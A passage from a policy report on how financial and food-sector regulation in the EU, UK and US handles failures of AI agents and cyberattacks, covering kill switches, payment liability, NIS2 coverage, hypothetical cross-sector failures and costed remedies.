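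The Treasury replied in April that existing rules require firms to manage the risks of AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) defended rules that apply whatever the technology. For example, the principles the Bank issued in 2023 for how banks should manage the risks of their models cover any kind of model, but include points relevant to AI.

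There is a good case for relying on general rules, because a bank can't escape them by changing its software, whereas lawmakers writing detailed rules have to guess which uses will matter. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses dates from before agents were common, and its main financial duties will start 16 months late. General rules can also be hard to evade in practice. When the Dutch tax authority blamed a poorly understood model for wrongly marking thousands of people as suspected fraudsters, the Dutch data protection regulator rejected the excuse. Reed and colleagues think the FCA would probably reject a similar excuse from a bank, although they note that the FCA's 2026 review of AI in retail finance left the question to future reform.

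The Bank also pointed out that many respondents to its 2022 consultation saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely. This shows only that the rules weren't holding firms back, and is poor evidence that they would stop a dangerous agent.

The main objection to general rules is that they depend on someone at the firm being able to foresee what its systems might do and control them. Reed and colleagues argue that with AI agents, firms must rely on suppliers for much of the necessary knowledge, and suppliers may keep it confidential or may not have it. They would extend accountability to those suppliers. Microsoft, which both the EU and Britain now oversee as a critical supplier, funded the research, though this extension would hardly be in its interest. Reed and colleagues also argue that duties can give firms a reason not to monitor their agents closely, because doing so creates evidence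 of the firms' own breaches.

Within three months of defending the existing approach, the Bank sounded less sure of it. At a central bankers' conference in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June, Breeden (2026) conceded in *Agents of change* that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She added that involving a person in every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. If a bank's agents took 100,000 actions a day, for example, and a person spent 30 seconds on each, the bank would need about 120 people checking actions for seven hours a day, and at that pace they would probably approve almost everything.

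Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took the speech as a signal that AI might need its own rules, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing ones were sufficient. Breeden was more cautious, saying that better governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed" without proposing a rule.

International bodies have been cautious too. On 10 June the FSB, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, opened a consultation on sound practices for AI. MEXC's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB "strongly" encouraged companies' boards to consider safeguards against risks from agents. A board could follow that advice without adopting any safeguards. The FSB cannot make law, so its practices will bind firms only if national regulators adopt them.

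The law is least clear on payments. American rules limit a customer's loss when someone moves money from her account without authority, but generally not when she gave that person her card or login. If she gives her login to an AI agent and it pays the wrong supplier $5,000, the bank can argue that she authorised the payment. She can reply that the exception applies only to persons, and that an agent isn't one. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Bill Foster, a congressman from Illinois, asked whether the law was ready for a payment that goes wrong because of an agent's actions. The British Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents.

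By October the FCA was planning a framework for agentic finance, and American supervisors were questioning banks about their control over agents. If supervisors find that one bank's agent has too much freedom, they can use existing powers to make the bank restrict it. But they have no equivalent power over the combined effect of 50 agents that each stay within their limits. The Flash Crash showed that this gap existed before AI, but agents that respond alike could make it matter more often.

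### What happens if every firm stops at once

Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reports that on 30 September 2026 Andrew Bailey called for an AI kill switch to come before regulation. Harding (2026), in *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, also reports Bailey's view that people must understand and control powerful AI before regulating it. In June, Breeden had raised the more specific possibility of switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

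A kill switch is easy to justify for a single firm. Knight Capital would have survived as an independent company if someone had cut off its router in the first minute. The switch also works without the agent's cooperation, because a broker or exchange can close the connection that carries the agent's orders.

The Flash Crash is the closest thing to a test of what happens when many firms stop trading at the same time. The official study found that many firms' automated systems paused that afternoon because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Each pause was prudent because it gave staff time to check what was happening. But these firms normally offered to buy, and the stock market stayed open without them. For some sell orders, the only bids left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be used, and shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, briefly traded at one cent.

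The same thing could happen in wheat. Suppose AI agents at ten firms are offering to buy a total of 5,000 contracts close to the current price, and everyone else is offering to buy 1,000. Merchants need to sell 2,000 to hedge grain they have just bought. With the agents trading, the merchants can sell without moving the price much. If all ten firms use their kill switches, half the merchants' contracts have no buyer near the current price. The price drops, which may trip the limits of firms that were still trading. A kill switch cancels orders without closing positions, so the ten firms still hold the contracts they had bought and can't sell them while their agents are switched off.

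Pausing the whole market is therefore safer than letting firms drop out one by one. In a full pause, nobody can trade at an absurd price, and the exchange can collect orders before it reopens. But the pause has to be well designed. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time after only about 15 minutes of trading. Investors had apparently rushed to sell before they were locked in. Regulators then dropped the circuit breaker.

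A switch that stopped only faulty AI would do less damage than a general halt, but exchanges don't have the information to target it that way. MiFID II requires traders to mark algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm that produced each one, but not the foundation model behind it. If 50 firms built their agents on one faulty model, the exchange would see 50 separate algorithms and might have to stop all automated trading. Adding the model's name to each order would be a cheap fix, provided firms know which models their suppliers use.

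Payments cannot be paused safely the way market trading can. Suppose a bank's AI agents release 20,000 payments a day to businesses, and its staff can check only 2,000 by hand. If the bank switches the agents off, 18,000 payments are late on the first day, and a mill may have to wait for the money it needs to buy grain. A customer with a second bank can manage for a while, unless all the banks have switched off agents built on the same model, in which case the second bank has the same backlog.

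Breeden raised two ideas that would help. Regulators could require important firms to have completely separate backup systems, or set up arrangements for one bank to take over another's basic services, as Ukraine did in 2022. A cheaper precaution is to keep a simple rule-based system ready to replace the agent. It could release any payment below £10,000 to a supplier the bank has paid before, and leave staff to check the rest. If that covered 90% of the payments, staff would have 2,000 left to check, which is as many as they could handle in a day.

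## Food rules and the gap between the two regimes

A bank supervisor can make a bank keep a simple backup for its payment agent. Food regulators rarely have such power over a supermarket's ordering system, because lawmakers designed food law mainly to keep dangerous food off the shelves. Every food business in the EU must be able to name who supplied an ingredient and which businesses bought the product, so inspectors can trace a contaminated batch and have it withdrawn. The FDA can order a recall, but none of these powers helps when safe food doesn't arrive.

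### Which food businesses EU law covers

The AI Act treats some AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its list covers only digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, not food. An AI system that orders bread for 2,000 shops is therefore not high-risk, although one that controls the fire alarms in a cloud company's data centre can be.

Adding food to the list would have a limited effect, because the heading covers only "safety components". The act's preamble describes these as parts that protect people or property but that the service doesn't need to run. A freezer alarm could qualify, but an ordering agent would not, because the shop needs it to trade.

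Cybersecurity law goes further, as the NIS2 directive requires firms in certain sectors to manage the risks to their networks and report serious incidents. According to *Cybersecurity Directive (NIS2) in the food industry*, from the Finnish Food Authority, which enforces the directive in Finland, it covers food wholesalers and industrial food producers with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both yearly turnover and balance sheet. A dairy with 30 staff, €15 million in turnover and a €12 million balance sheet is therefore covered. Smaller firms are covered only in special cases, such as when they are a country's sole provider of an essential service.

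The Finnish interpretation excludes farms, shops, restaurants, storage and transport, whatever their size. A supermarket group may still be covered through a wholesale or manufacturing business, so coverage can depend on how the group has organised its companies.

Supervision is light even for the food companies that the EU's NIS2 directive covers. Most count as "important" rather than "essential", and the directive's preamble says that authorities have no general obligation to supervise important firms. Authorities act after they receive evidence of a breach, though they can also take immediate decisions when they know of an imminent risk. The October attack on French refrigeration gave authorities elsewhere three weeks' notice of such a risk, but this power did not extend to ordinary shops.

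The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with physical threats, such as floods, accidents and sabotage, and leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. Governments had until July 2026 to choose the firms it covers. According to the directive's preamble, they should choose food businesses only from logistics, wholesale and large-scale industrial production, and only those with a significant market share. A chosen firm must plan how it would resume service, including through alternative supply chains. It gets ten months to comply, so many of these duties will not apply until mid-2027.

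| | NIS2 | Critical Entities Resilience Directive | EU rules on new equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | Outside at any size | Outside at any size | No duties as a user |
| Shop that sells only to the public | Outside at any size | Outside at any size | No duties as a user |
| Wholesaler, mill, dairy or meat plant | Inside if medium-sized or larger | Inside only if large and chosen by its government | No duties as a user |
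| Equipment maker | Inside if medium-sized or larger, for its own networks | Outside | Inside at any size |

### Rules for the equipment itself

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product with software that can connect to a network, including those from small equipment makers, but it mostly exempts old products. Since September 2026, makers have had to report attacks on their products, including equipment they no longer support. But Martin (2026) reports in *EU cyber law won't force fixes for fridge controllers* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that makers need not fix a product sold before 11 December 2027 or one whose support has ended. For newer products, the support period must reflect how long people will use them and will normally be at least five years, though a freezer controller can last much longer.

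The act may have sped up the end of support for old controllers. In October 2025 Danfoss, which made most of the controllers attacked in France, told customers that supporting its old products would bring new legal obligations to keep updating them. ENISA reads the act as creating no such duty for units already in shops, so Danfoss may have been overcautious, but shop owners were still left with controllers that nobody would repair.

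Suing the maker is unlikely to help her either. Martin notes that revised liability rules, which take effect for new products in December 2026, will let courts treat a missing security update as a defect. But those rules cover injury and damage to private property, and exclude property used only for business. A grocer could not use them to claim for a freezer full of spoiled meat, even if the controller were new.

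A new machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers milking robots, feeding machines and much other farm equipment, though tractors mostly come under separate vehicle rules. If a machine relies on a self-learning system for a safety function, an outside body must assess that system. Control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks that could make the machine dangerous. A supervisor must also be able to stop a self-driving field machine remotely.

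These requirements protect people, and in some cases animals and property, from dangerous machines. A milking robot that stops moving after a bad update is safe in this sense, even though it leaves 60 cows unmilked.

### What the EU proposed after the refrigeration attacks

The European Commission's first response was to share information. On 3 November it held two coordination meetings, one with national authorities through the EU's network for large cyber crises (Xinhua's *EU says supermarket cyberattacks not isolated, investigations ongoing* (2026)). It also planned to review supermarkets' backup arrangements in its Security College, a meeting of all the commissioners about threats to the EU, but had not set a date (Stanciuc's *EU Commission will review supermarket defences after fridge cyberattacks* (2026)).

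A week later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the European Parliament that governments should apply the rules they already had. Europa Press' *Bruselas advierte de que los ciberataques a supermercados* (2026) reports her view that fully applying NIS2 and the Cyber Solidarity Act, a law on joint responses to attacks, could have prevented some incidents or made them much less harmful. That is plausible for the food factories and wholesalers among the victims, but much less so for shops outside NIS2, which would have had no new duties even if every government had fully applied it.

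Virkkunen also wanted more resources for ENISA and firm dates for removing "high-risk" suppliers such as Huawei and ZTE from telecoms networks. *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) describes the supplier-focused overhaul of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that the Commission had already proposed in January 2026. Removing Chinese network equipment is justified on other grounds, but it would not have protected the freezers, because the main controller maker is Danish.

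Christophe Hansen, the agriculture commissioner, held supermarket chains responsible first. In an interview covered by Tageblatt's *Luxemburgs EU-Kommissar Christophe Hansen nimmt Supermärkte in die Pflicht* (2026), he said some had let their systems fall out of date to save money. But most of the hijacked controllers were too old to update, so the chains would have had to replace them.

The chains' delay may have been a rational business decision. Suppose a new controller costs €10,000 and an attack costs a shop €135,000, the average loss at the two shops in Alsace. Replacing the controller pays only if the owner expects at least a 7.4% chance of an attack during the new controller's lifetime. Few owners would have put the chance that high before October 2026. But the owner's calculation leaves out the harm to customers when their local shop is closed, which is the usual argument for a legal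 minimum.

### American agencies short of staff and practice

The United States defines the food sector more broadly than the EU does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Ownership, Control, and Influence (FOCI) Risks*, the US sector includes farms, grain elevators, meatpackers and supermarkets, and USDA and the FDA lead the government's work on it. But companies in the sector have few cybersecurity duties. The FDA requires larger food factories to plan against deliberate, large-scale contamination. That rule exempts farms and companies with sales below about $10 million, and a factory does not break it if attackers shut down production without contaminating food.

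A 2021 law gave USDA and the FDA 16 requirements related to the food sector's cybersecurity. In November 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor, reported that the agencies had fallen short on five of them, all in information sharing and emergency preparedness (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2026). The FDA, for instance, had not met a requirement to plan for food-related cyber emergencies (Beach, *GAO reports cyber threat problems at FDA and USDA*, 2026).

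Two of the gaps matter most in a fast failure: USDA and the FDA had held no exercises on a cyberattack against the sector since 2024, and they did not share threat information in real time with CISA, the cybersecurity agency that could warn others (GAO's *Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern*). If criminals attacked a dairy in Ohio overnight and its manager called USDA that morning, a dairy in Indiana with the same equipment might not hear about it until the next night.

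Both agencies blamed a lack of money and staff. The Record reported in about 2024 that the responsible USDA office had a $1 million budget, 55 employees and many other duties. A million dollars would not pay 55 salaries, so the figure probably leaves out most staff costs, but even the full amount would be small for a sector with 1.9 million farms. Companies told GAO that layoffs and turnover at federal agencies had disrupted their work, and one had lost its main contact. The problem is real, but GAO interviewed only six private organisations, too few to show how common it is.

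GAO made three recommendations to the health department, which includes the FDA, and two to USDA, asking them to complete the missing work and decide whether they need to reallocate or request money for it. The health department agreed. USDA disagreed and asked GAO to remove the two addressed to it or direct them elsewhere. GAO can't force an agency to act, so the FDA may end up with a plan for cyber emergencies that its main partner has not accepted. The findings about the missing work are better supported than the same report's claim about meat prices, because the auditors could compare the agencies' actions with the legal requirements.

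The Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act would require USDA to hold an exercise every year. Its sponsors introduced the bill in 2024 and, after it lapsed with that Congress, reintroduced it in February 2025. It was still awaiting a vote at the end of 2025. The Cipher Brief's *America's food supply has a cyber problem* reports that the bill authorises $1 million a year for studies and exercises, and requires USDA to draw on experts in public health, emergency management, transport, energy, water and cybersecurity, a list that does not include finance.

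Mandatory incident reporting has also been delayed. A 2022 law required CISA to write rules under which companies in critical sectors must report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. CISA's 2024 draft would exempt most small businesses. It included criteria to cover important small firms in many sectors, but none for food. The final rule was due in October 2025, but CISA postponed it until at least May 2026.

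### Britain's missing sector

The British government counts food among its 13 critical national infrastructure sectors, but does not regulate the sector's cybersecurity as it does that of energy or water. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would leave that unchanged. It builds on existing rules for energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital services, and adds data centres and the larger companies that run other firms' IT.

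A supermarket would therefore have no new duties, while an outside company that manages its computers might have several. Those duties would help if attackers came in through the IT company, but not if the supermarket's own ordering agent failed. Ministers could use the bill to add sectors later without a new act. The 2025 cyberattacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, which left gaps on some shelves, gave them a reason to consider adding food.

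### Three failures on the border

Three hypothetical failures show where food and financial rules leave no one responsible. All three are set in the EU, where both sets of rules are most detailed, and none involves an attacker.

Suppose 2,000 independent grocers use the same AI agent to order stock. After an update, the agent wrongly treats a quiet holiday week as a lasting fall in demand and cuts bread orders by 40%. If each shop normally sells 500 loaves a day, customers are 400,000 loaves short each day. The company that supplies the agent could see the cut across all 2,000 shops. But a wholesaler that does 30% of its trade with these grocers would see its total orders fall by only 12%, which could be mistaken for a slow day.

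Probably nobody has to report an AI agent's bad orders. NIS2 defines an incident as something that compromises data or the availability or security of a service, and an agent that sends bad orders on time is still running normally. The AI Act lets authorities act against any AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but a bread shortage would rarely meet that test while other shops were open. Even if it did, an authority could give the supplier up to 15 working days to correct the fault, whereas the bread would be missing the next day.

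Suppose a bank's payment agent flags 300 food wholesalers for money laundering because their payments jump before a holiday, and freezes their accounts on a Friday evening. The bank must report major incidents to its supervisor quickly, but whether an incident counts as major depends on criteria such as the share of customers affected, the length of the disruption and the cost. If the bank has a million customers, the 300 wholesalers are 0.03% of them. The criteria also include how important the affected customers are, mainly to the bank's own business and to markets, but not whether a city depends on them for food.

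The supervisor could order the bank to correct the agent. But bank staff can't simply release money that they suspect is criminal, and the law may forbid them to tell a customer why the money is being held. The bank must restore its service, but no rule requires it to restore a milk wholesaler's payments before a furniture shop's. Supervisors must pass reports of major incidents to cybersecurity authorities, but they have no general duty to tell a food ministry.

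Finally, suppose many firms' trading agents misread a harvest forecast and push Paris wheat futures from €200 to €230 a tonne for a week. A miller who buys futures on 10,000 tonnes at €230 has overpaid by €300,000 once the price falls back. This failure has by far the best oversight of the three, because the exchange can watch every order and pause trading, and the financial regulator can make a firm cut its position. But if each agent acted honestly on its own misreading, nobody broke a rule, and no authority has a duty to correct the price or repay the miller.

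In the table, "gap" marks a point where no authority has the power or duty to act outside a declared emergency.

| | Who would see it | Who could stop it | Who must restore service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering agent cuts bread orders | Its supplier, and perhaps wholesalers. Gap: no authority need be told | The supplier or each grocer. Gap: no authority could act in time | Gap: nobody, beyond what contracts require |
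| Payment agent freezes wholesalers | The bank, and its supervisor if the incident counts as major | The bank, or its supervisor by order | The bank. Gap: no authority can put food firms first |
| Trading agents distort wheat prices | The exchange and the market regulator | The exchange or the regulator | The exchange must keep the market running. Gap: nobody must correct the price |

American and British law would leave the ordering agent in much the same position. Food and financial authorities already have one formal link for wheat prices. An EU financial regulator must consult the public bodies that oversee the market for physical crops before restricting a financial product because it threatens that market, but no similar duty covers payments to food companies.

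### What the remedies would cost

Joint exercises are the cheapest remedy. The American bill's studies and exercises would cost $1 million a year, an eleventh of the ransom JBS paid. Banks and financial regulators already practise for cyberattacks together, so a government could start by inviting two wholesalers and a supermarket to the next session. But officials may not act on what they learn. They can discover during an exercise that nobody has the food ministry's telephone number and still not have it a year later, so an exercise is worth repeating only if someone has to publish what went wrong and fix it.

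Shared incident reporting would let one authority notice when faults at a bank and a wholesaler had the same cause. If 5,000 food companies each filed two reports a year, and each report took ten hours of work at €50 an hour, reporting would cost €5 million a year. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal for reports under several EU laws, including NIS2 and the rules for banks, which should reduce that cost.

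Companies may still withhold information. The preamble to the EU's NIS2 directive says that worries about competition law and liability have discouraged firms from sharing what they know. Small firms may not join the American food industry's voluntary information-sharing group at all, which, according to Cybersecurity Dive, leaves them vulnerable to attacks that can disrupt the larger companies relying on them. More reports also help little if the authority receiving them doesn't pass them on, a problem GAO found at USDA and the FDA.

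Banks in the EU must keep registers of their technology suppliers. If large food companies did the same, officials could compare the registers and find, say, that a region's main dairy and its main bank both relied on one small software firm. If each register took 40 hours of work, registers for 5,000 companies would cost about €10 million in the first year. But the finished list would be valuable to an attacker, would soon be out of date, and would miss suppliers that the companies don't know about.

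Finland has a practical alternative for internet-connected equipment. Food companies covered by NIS2 must give the Finnish Food Authority their internet addresses, which the national cybersecurity agency can use to look for exposed devices and warn their owners. The directive doesn't cover shops, so they are not included. Extending the scheme to them would probably have done more against the November attacks than a long register of contracts, although it would still miss a controller that an installer had connected through another company's line.

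Manual fallback would help most with the failed ordering agent. A large shop that sells 3,000 products can't easily order them all by hand, because it would take 12.5 hours at 15 seconds each. Ordering the 300 that matter most would take an hour and a quarter. Training two people in each shop for four hours a year, at €20 an hour, would cost a chain of 500 shops €80,000 a year. But skills fade when people seldom use them, and a retailer that has cut its ordering staff will not rehire them for an emergency. A software rule that repeats last week's order whenever the new one looks absurd may be the better fallback for ordinary weeks, because it needs no skill.

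Minimum stocks give a country time to respond to a food shortage, whatever the cause. Switzerland already requires companies to hold several months' supply of staples such as grain, sugar and cooking oil. Suppose a country of 10 million people stored three months of flour, at 5 kilograms per person a month and €0.50 a kilogram. The flour would cost €75 million to buy. If storage, interest and waste came to 10% a year, the running cost would be €7.5 million a year, or 75 cents a person. But such stocks can't replace fresh milk, and they don't help a shop that can't take payment. Mills may also hold less of their own grain once they know the public reserve is there.

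There is a strong case against putting one cross-sector body in charge of these risks, as some reformers want. The new body would have to learn from dairy inspectors how long a tank of milk will keep, and from bank supervisors how to restart a payment system. The US already has a cross-sector agency, CISA, but USDA and the FDA don't send it threat information in real time. EU governments don't need a new body to assess how far critical sectors depend on one another, because the Critical Entities Resilience Directive already requires them to do so.

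The frozen accounts are an example of what sector regulators would still miss if they worked alone. The bank supervisor would understand the fault but might not realise that shops would run out of milk on Sunday. A narrower duty on banks would deal with this. They could mark the accounts of essential food suppliers and tell both the supervisor and the food ministry whenever they freeze more than a handful at once. Officials would need to agree on which suppliers are essential, and every wholesaler would want to be included. The ministry would also need someone on call outside office hours.
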